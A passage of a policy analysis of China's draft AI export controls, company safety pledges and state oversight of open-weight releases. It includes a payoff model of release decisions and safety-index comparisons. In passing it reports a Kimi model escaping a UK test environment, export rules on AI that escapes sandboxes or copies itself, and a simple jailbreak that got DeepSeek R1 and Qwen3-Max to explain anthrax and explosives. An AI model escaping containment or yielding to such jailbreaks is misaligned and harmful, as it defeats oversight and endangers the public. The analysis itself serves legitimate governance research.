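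Other events could explain the same changes. Moonshot had its own reason to make the next version of Kimi K3 safer, because the model had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute and the researchers said it lacked cybersecurity controls. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber abilities would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". He was speaking about the danger, and Ding and Anderson quote no company that gives the draft as its reason. Zhipu had already delayed GLM-5.3 for security checks in August.

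None of the AI entries in Akin's summary covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, so export rules alone would not explain Alibaba's work to prevent it.

Comparing the domestic and foreign versions of Hy4 would help show whether the draft export rule caused Tencent to weaken the model. If Tencent weakened it only to comply with the rule, it had little reason to weaken the version that stays in China, so a stronger domestic version would support that explanation. Identical versions would suggest a broader concern about misuse, or a wish to avoid the cost of maintaining two models. No public comparison is known. The evidence is consistent with the draft adding to existing pressure, but it doesn't show that Tencent or Moonshot would have acted differently without it.

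The comment period ended on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft, and MOFCOM is not known to have published a final catalogue by early December. The registration duty therefore remains in force, but the proposed bans and licence requirements have not yet taken effect.

### Preventing misuse and keeping an advantage

MOFCOM justifies the cyber prohibition as protection against misuse. Its spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use such tools to attack critical infrastructure and government systems, and that China wanted AI to remain under human control. The draft would also prohibit the export of techniques that make disease-causing organisms more dangerous, which gives some support to the stated aim of preventing misuse, because those techniques aren't a Chinese speciality with commercial value to protect, as methods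 for making cheaper solar cells are.

The draft's thresholds for large models are harder to explain as a safeguard against misuse. A model can qualify by ranking in the world's top ten for training efficiency, which has little to do with how much harm it can cause. It can also qualify on safety performance, so a model could need a licence because it was unusually safe. These criteria make sense as a way to protect valuable technology, but hardly as a way to keep dangerous models from spreading.

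The same is true of MOFCOM's promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model that can help an amateur attack a hospital loses commercial value when a better one appears, but it remains dangerous. The exclusion for online access also protects the technology better than it protects possible victims. A foreign attacker could still use a restricted model through its API if the developer's filters failed, while a foreign competitor would get no weights to study.

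Chinese commentary on the draft is mostly about the advantage it could give China. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan argued that the catalogue could stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies. An opinion article in HK01, *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), calls the listed technologies strategic assets that give China bargaining power against the United States. Neither is an official MOFCOM statement, but the new AI entries appear in the catalogue alongside solar production lines and drug platforms, which is consistent with their account.

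ChinaTalk sorts the AI entries by purpose, placing large models and chips mainly under intellectual property protection, and cyber tools and training data mainly under state security. This is probably the best reading, though ChinaTalk also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property matters to national security. Officials who share that view wouldn't feel they had to choose between the two aims.

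Automatic licences for open releases serve neither aim well, because anyone can obtain published weights, including competitors and criminals. The provision makes more sense as a way to promote the worldwide use of Chinese models, which the government also wants. When that goal conflicts with control over a large general-purpose model, the draft favours publication.

### Danger inside China

Export rules apply when technology leaves the country. If DeepSeek gave a dangerous model to a company in Shenzhen, MOFCOM would have no export to license, and the company could use the model to probe a hospital's network in Chengdu without breaking the export rules. Chinese law punishes hacking, but it applies when someone attacks, long after the developer has decided to release the model.

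The prohibition on malicious-code tools has the same gap. It would stop a company from sending such a tool abroad, but not from building one, testing it or selling it to another Chinese company. Some officials may want companies to remain free to do these things. According to World Journal, officials in the summer talks worried that the United States would use Mythos against China, and they agreed with Chinese security companies that the country needed advanced cyber AI of its own.

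Refusing to license an open release could still reduce the danger within China, because weights can't be published openly to China alone. Someone would soon copy them from a public Chinese site to Hugging Face. If MOFCOM barred Zhipu from exporting the weights of a new GLM model, Zhipu would in practice have to give up publishing them openly. It could still supply them to selected Chinese customers under contract, but amateurs in China would lose access, as would everyone abroad.

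## Whether state oversight replaces agreements between firms

MOFCOM could refuse Zhipu an export licence, which would in practice force it to give up an open release. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no such power over Zhipu, and nothing the three companies have signed gives it to them. If officials used their power whenever a model was dangerous, the companies would hardly need an agreement with one another. The five tests of substitution show how far each pledge, policy and rule is from replacing such an agreement.

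### Five measures compared

| Test | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments | DeepSeek's policy | Service rules | Export draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover severe harms? | Yes. Each company must set limits for severe risks. | Barely. A company's risk baselines can concern anything. | Yes. It names four severe risks. | Barely. The 31 listed risks mostly concern content. | Partly. It bans some attack tools, but no known AI entry covers biological misuse. |
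| Does it apply to publishing weights? | Probably. "Deploy" has no definition, but an upload fits the word. | Partly. Open-source projects need "appropriate" measures. | Yes. DeepSeek assesses weights separately from online access. | No, on a plain reading. An upload isn't a public service. | Yes. A first upload is an export, but the licence is automatic. |
| Does it reach the strongest models and all domestic rivals? | No. Of the three firms, only Zhipu signed. | Partly. All three signed, but Moonshot is not known to have done so. | No. It binds only DeepSeek. | Partly. It reaches every public chatbot in China, but not a model without one. | Mostly. It reaches any Chinese developer whose model passes a threshold. |
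| Can an outsider check compliance? | No. Nobody has the power to inspect. | No. CAICT has published only general summaries. | Hardly. The safety margin is in an internal record. | Partly. Regulators can test a service before launch, but mostly for content. | Partly. Officials learn that a release is coming, not how dangerous it is. |
| Has it changed a release? | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown for weights | Possibly. Three companies launched models with weaker hacking skills after the draft. |

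The Seoul commitments and DeepSeek's policy address the right dangers but bind too few companies, while officials wrote the state's industry-wide rules mostly for other purposes. The export draft comes closest to addressing those dangers across the whole industry. Colville reports in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the draft's banned cyber tools include AI that is good at escaping from sandboxes (sealed test environments) or copying itself, so the draft also touches on loss of control. MOFCOM could close much of the remaining gap if, before granting a licence, it asked for the kind of test results and red-line analysis that DeepSeek's policy describes.

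DeepSeek posted the policy used in its column on the evening of 3 December, and the file was gone from its website the next day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). The Chinese news site worked from copies that social media users had saved, and it gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have wanted to correct the text, and the internal policy that the file summarises may still apply. But a rule that a company can take down overnight, without saying whether it still follows it, is a poor basis for a rival's plans.

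### Why neither rival holds back first

Suppose DeepSeek and Zhipu have each trained a model that can guide an amateur through shutting down a hospital's network, and each must decide whether to publish the weights. Each business starts at 10 points on an invented scale. If only one company publishes, it takes users worth 4 points from the other. If either model is published, attacks follow, and each company loses 3 points because customers and regulators trust it less. Publishing the second model causes no further loss, because attackers already have a similar one.

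| | Zhipu withholds | Zhipu publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek withholds** | DeepSeek 10, Zhipu 10 | DeepSeek 3, Zhipu 11 |
| **DeepSeek publishes** | DeepSeek 11, Zhipu 3 | DeepSeek 7, Zhipu 7 |

DeepSeek does better by publishing whatever Zhipu does. It gets 11 rather than 10 if Zhipu withholds, and 7 rather than 3 if Zhipu publishes. The same is true for Zhipu, so both publish and get 7, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both withheld. The hospital, which isn't in the table, loses more than either company. The companies face a free-rider problem, because each would like the other to be the one that holds back.

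A promise alone doesn't solve the problem, because a company still gains a point by breaking it. A promise could be enough if the companies lost more from the attacks. If the loss were 5 points instead of 3, DeepSeek would get 9 by publishing alone, less than the 10 it gets when both withhold. Each company would then keep its promise as long as it expected the other to, and an agreement would be useful because it would create that expectation.

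Now suppose the loss is 3 again, as it was originally, but the state fines any Chinese company 5 points for publishing such a model. If Zhipu withholds, DeepSeek gets 6 by publishing and 10 by withholding. If Zhipu publishes, DeepSeek gets 2 by publishing and 3 by withholding. DeepSeek therefore does better by withholding, whatever Zhipu does. The same is true of Zhipu, so both withhold and get 10, and neither has to trust the other. A fine of 2 would be too small, because DeepSeek would still publish if it expected Zhipu to do so.

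If the rival is American or French, the Chinese fine applies only to DeepSeek. DeepSeek withholds, but the foreign company still gets 11 points by publishing and 10 by withholding, so it publishes. DeepSeek ends up with 3 points instead of the 7 it would have had without the rule, and the hospital is no safer. Chinese officials would then have good reason to relax the rule.

How much this matters depends on who else can publish a comparable model. Webster wrote in Transpacifica in July 2026 that Chinese developers supplied practically all of the world's up-to-date open language models. While that remains true, a rule binding all Chinese developers would cover most of the companies that could release a comparable model if DeepSeek withheld its own. That may soon change. Shivam reports that Nvidia and other companies are working with developers to expand access to open models. The example leaves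 out that a Chinese company also gives up an advantage over closed American competitors when it withholds its weights.

In both the Seoul and the AIIA commitments, each company makes its own promises, which don't depend on what the others do. Neither set of commitments requires Zhipu to withhold a model if DeepSeek does, or gives either company a way to check whether the other has kept its word.

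Some American developers take their rivals into account, but mainly as a reason to do less. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. DeepSeek's policy has a similar effect, because a rival's release can relax the policy's conditions. Such a clause could support an agreement if it also required a company to withhold a model when its rivals withheld theirs. Someone would still have to check that rivals were doing so, or each company could assume the others were not and release its own model.

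### The power to stop a release

One view is that pledges add little because the Chinese state can stop any release it considers dangerous. Webster, in Tech Policy Press, treats that power as certain. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the export draft as Beijing making clear that it can shut off the flow of models. *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, describes the draft as a veto that the government promises not to use. None of the three writers concludes that pledges are useless, though they would be if officials could be relied on to use the power well.

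Developers' attitudes also support this view. Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), which draws on conversations about China's AI industry. Labs with that attitude will probably do what regulators require but little to meet voluntary commitments.

Chatbot censorship shows how much companies will do when a rule is binding. For *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu put political questions to four Chinese models, both on the companies' own platforms and on Hugging Face, where the CAC's censorship applies less strictly. She concluded that the rules had narrowed what the models would say without making them useless for open-ended questions. If the state can enforce political limits this way, it could presumably also make developers test their models for hacking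 ability.

One objection to relying on state oversight is that the state has not used its power to stop dangerous releases. Webster infers from this inaction that officials found the risk acceptable. That is probably right, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous models such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 were. Officials may have accepted the risk because they thought it was small, because the benefits were large, or because foreigners would bear most of the harm. They may also never have measured it. Only a well-founded judgement that the risk was small would reassure people outside China, such as those running a hospital in Germany.

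According to Webster, the benefits of open models play a large part in the decision. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies, and help start-ups attract investment and staff. They also challenge the high prices of American developers while Washington restricts China's access to chips. A government that values these benefits might allow a release despite its worries. Webster doesn't claim that Beijing has settled the question, and he thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests could still change officials' minds.

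A defender of the first view could reply that regulators can influence developers without stopping a release. Companies that fear a veto will avoid provoking one, and the weaker hacking skills of the latest Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot models may be an example. But this works only if companies know what officials would object to. The export draft gives them some idea for attack tools, but almost none for a general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon. To use the veto well, officials would need tests and thresholds, which a good pledge might supply.

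### Pledges as drafts of later rules

Singer's argument about the AIIA commitments rests on precedent, since the alliance's earlier work became a basis for state rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, an article on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more direct route. It argues that published safety policies requiring developers to test for dangerous abilities before deployment are a reasonable way to carry out the Communist Party's stated goals for AI. It adds that the Chinese government already has the tools to make such policies compulsory. On this view, voluntary promises matter because they show officials what a workable rule looks like.

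Officials now seem to be looking for such rules. A Chinese standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release open models and how others reuse them, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. These could cover the decision to release a model, which the service rules do not. Ding and Anderson report that in early November an official at the state's economic planner said the agency was speeding up new safety standards and that China intended to build security measures into AI development.

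Industry bodies can help the people who write these standards, because a test is of little use if companies won't take part in it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) says CAICT's safety benchmark stands out among Chinese ones partly because CAICT works with the AIIA, an alliance that brings in the companies. The new round assesses how autonomously AI can write code, among other things.

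DeepSeek's policy shows how a safety threshold can spread without a law requiring it. 观察者网 reports that the company based its red lines on version 2.0 of the risk framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The earlier source for this claim was an article labelled as AI-generated. The policy has five red lines across the four risk areas, and each depends on where someone would use the model, who poses the threat and what the model would enable them to do. If DeepSeek can apply these lines to its own releases, Zhipu and Alibaba would find it harder to tell a regulator that requiring them is impractical.

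However, this example also weakens the case for pledges. DeepSeek used a framework other than the Seoul or AIIA commitments. The AIIA text has no severe-risk thresholds for a regulator to adopt, and Zhipu isn't known to have written the ones it promised at Seoul. TC260 discussed biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control in September 2024, so it couldn't have taken these concerns from the AIIA commitments, which came three months later and barely mention such dangers. Because CAICT drafted the AIIA commitments, a regulator that borrowed from them would mostly be borrowing from another part of the state.

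Supporters could reply that a pledge prepares companies for regulation even if it contains no usable threshold. A company that has had a safety team and a red-teaming routine since 2025 can comply with a compulsory test sooner than one starting from nothing, and has less reason to lobby against it. This is plausible, but CAICT's summaries are too general to show whether companies formed these teams because of the pledge or already had them. The planned standard on agent safety and the rules on open models will be better evidence. If they contain thresholds that companies first adopted voluntarily, the second view will have an example from frontier AI.

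### Lag and profit

A more sceptical view is that neither the pledges nor the state has constrained Chinese developers much. On this view, they published their models because openness was good for business and the models were not yet among the most dangerous. No single author defends all of this view, but several support parts of it. Webster attributes Alibaba's closed models to company strategy. Meinhardt and colleagues describe various commercial strategies built on open weights, along with substantial government support that may not last. Webster also cites a joint American and British government analysis, which found that recent Chinese models lagged significantly in offensive cyber ability.

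This view explains the record up to July 2026 well. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both came out under at least one pledge with no sign of a severe-risk threshold, and Alibaba's decisions mostly followed its commercial needs.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tested several models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal benchmark of exploiting flaws in compiled software. In a passage that Willison quotes, the team reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of what a program does next in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

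Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in how people see open models. The gap between 4% and 6% is too small to show much about which model is better. But the rise from zero suggests that GLM-5.3 had crossed an important threshold, as Anthropic's team concluded. A large lag therefore no longer explains why publishing was acceptable. Zhipu did delay releasing the weights, and three other companies later launched models with reduced hacking skills, so something besides lag and the wish to win users seems to have influenced their decisions.

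These steps may have done the companies little commercial harm. Zhipu lost about two weeks, and few customers choose a model for its ability to attack networks. The companies may also have had business reasons to act, such as avoiding American sanctions or trouble with MOFCOM. Almost any restraint can be explained as self-interest in this way, but the explanation would fail if a company withheld a dangerous model while a rival with a similar one was taking its customers. No Chinese developer is known to have done that, so profit and lag remain the best explanation for most of the record, with the events since August as a partial exception.

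### Did the Seoul signatory do better?

If the Seoul commitments influenced the companies that signed them, Zhipu should have a better safety record than Alibaba and DeepSeek. The *AI Safety Index* allows a rough comparison. For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey until 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew, and they could decide how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale that runs to 4.3.

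| Area | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Highest of the nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |

Zhipu scored a hundredth of a point higher than Alibaba, which is not a meaningful difference on a scale based on expert judgement. Alibaba scored higher on governance. The three companies with failing overall grades were DeepSeek, xAI (0.65) and the French company Mistral (0.33). Of these, xAI and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments.

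The risk assessment grades matter most for the release decision. They cover tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and outside testing before release. All three Chinese companies received an F in this category because they gave the reviewers little or nothing to assess. Zhipu was the only one of the three that had promised such assessments at Seoul, but it could show no more than the other two.

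Even the slightly better grades for safety frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's index are weak evidence that signing pledges improved the companies' behaviour, because the grades partly reward signing itself. None of the three companies had published a framework, and the institute explains that developers without one gained credit only for signing relevant commitments, although Zhipu and Alibaba also gained a little for having dedicated safety teams. A reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference".

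Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, and the Future of Life Institute calls it more transparent than its Chinese peers. But its overall grade in the winter edition was a D, the same as DeepSeek's and just above Alibaba's D-. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists GLM-4.6, R1 and Qwen3-Max as the models reviewed for that edition.

The summer evidence is out of date for all three companies. It ends two weeks before Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 and more than two months before the company delayed those of GLM-5.3. It also does not cover Alibaba's work on Qwen4-Max or DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek would now probably rank above Zhipu on written rules for withholding weights, although the disappearance of its policy document complicates that judgement.

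The panel also considered whether state oversight makes up for the missing frameworks. The institute gave its reviewers background on Chinese regulation so they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by American and European disclosure practices. It says the three companies' ratings largely reflect that regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. But it criticises leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity". That criticism would be less fair if Chinese regulators tested models for those risks before release.

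### SemiAnalysis counts the published tests

In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases to see how many had published safety results. The releases dated from 2021 to 15 September 2026 and came from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. According to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, only 31 had a safety result that researchers could match to a specific model, and nine had one at or before launch. Researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The remaining 13 may have had disclosures that were too vague to count.

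According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the researchers included 741 product models and 116 research models, and searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports. They counted a result if it contained a number or a substantial finding on harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. They did not count a general statement that the company had tested the model, and they did not count a main model's result for its other sizes and versions.

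That last choice makes the percentage look worse for a company such as Alibaba, which publishes many sizes of each model. A single thorough report on Qwen might cover the most capable version and leave several small ones in the "no result" group. SemiAnalysis therefore warned against using the figures to rank the companies by safety, and it acknowledged that a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. The Reuters report has no comparable count for American developers, so the 3.6% figure doesn't establish that Chinese companies disclose less. Leading American developers do, however, publish safety reports for some major models.

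The timing of the results is more worrying than the percentage. Of the 31 releases, 22 had no result until after launch, which is too late to affect a decision to release open weights.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests across cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding applies to all three companies and doesn't depend on how SemiAnalysis counted model sizes and versions. Zhipu's scores for GLM-5.3 cover only cyber ability. Alibaba made its claims about Qwen4-Max after the count, but they would probably not change the finding because the company named no dangerous-capability tests. On public evidence, Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, has disclosed somewhat more about cyber risk than the other two, but none of the three has shown that it would have withheld a dangerous model.

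### Relying on oversight from abroad

A foreign government may want to rely on Chinese oversight instead of preparing for every new model as a possible weapon. A foreign developer might want to know whether its Chinese competitors will withhold dangerous weights before it withholds its own. Both would need to know what Chinese officials test, but they can't learn this from the service filings because the results aren't public.

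China has no obvious body to vouch for its models abroad. CnAISDA presents itself as the Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it was a network whose main function was to represent China in international discussions. It did not appear to have the structure to test frontier models independently. British officials could discuss loss of control with its members but could not expect test results from them for the next GLM model.

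Researchers at the China Media Project got DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to make anthrax and explosives, using a simple jailbreak that OpenAI had blocked long before. One scientist quoted in *Nature* had praised R1 as the work of the most regulated AI company in the world. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, a newsletter article from late 2025, responds to a *Nature* opinion piece that described China as the world leader in AI governance and urged other countries to engage.

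Weak refusals don't prove a severe risk, but they matter to foreign governments because they show that strict regulation of a company doesn't necessarily make its models safe in the ways that foreigners care about. The argument for engagement published in *Nature* can still hold, since a government can negotiate with Beijing without trusting its existing controls.

Outsiders depend less on trust once a model's weights are public. Foreign governments can test the model themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and see what Chinese oversight has let through. A series of dangerous models would be good evidence that the oversight doesn't work.

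A successful Chinese restriction could be much harder to see. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three things that might happen when a Chinese developer builds a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. The state could let the company release it with little interference. It could limit access to ministries at first, then extend it to trusted companies and later to some consumers. Or the model could remain inside laboratories and ministries, with outsiders hearing only rumours. In the last case, the weights would be safer from criminals, but foreign governments might fear that China was keeping a cyber weapon for itself. They would have little reason to ask their own developers to show restraint in return.

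Foreign companies that use Chinese models have a different concern. China technology specialist Samm Sacks, quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, argues that what matters is who owns and operates the server a model runs on. A German hospital worried about its patients' data can run Qwen on its own machines, but this doesn't protect it from an attacker who runs a stronger model on another server.

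These users may also worry that Beijing will restrict too much. Homeland Security News Wire reports that Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 is built on DeepSeek V3 and Singapore's Sea-Lion on Qwen. If MOFCOM stopped granting automatic licences, the developers of Rakuten AI and Sea-Lion would keep the weights they already had but lose access to improved versions. To rely on Chinese oversight, they would need to know that officials block releases because the models are dangerous, not to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The export draft combines the two aims, so developers couldn't tell from a refusal alone which one was behind it.

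Talks between China and the United States could help with some of this. The two governments launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic about it. After a summit between Xi and Trump in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

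An incident channel would help if, for example, hackers used a Chinese open model against American hospitals. Officials could share what they knew about the attack and avoid mistaking criminals for the Chinese state. But by then the model's weights would already be public. As announced, neither the channel nor the dialogue lets one country inspect the other's models before release.

The dialogue could eventually address the free-rider problem between Chinese and foreign companies. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop together on the same verifiable terms. Beijing could bind all Chinese developers at once, and more firmly than an agreement between DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu could, but Washington would need equivalent power over American developers.

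For open weights, the two governments could start with a narrower measure than a pause, each requiring its developers to run the same tests before uploading a model and to withhold the weights if the model exceeded an agreed limit. Testers from the other country could repeat some of those tests through restricted online access, without receiving the weights. This access may be the hardest part to negotiate, because the testers would learn something about a rival's most advanced technology, which both governments now treat as a strategic asset.
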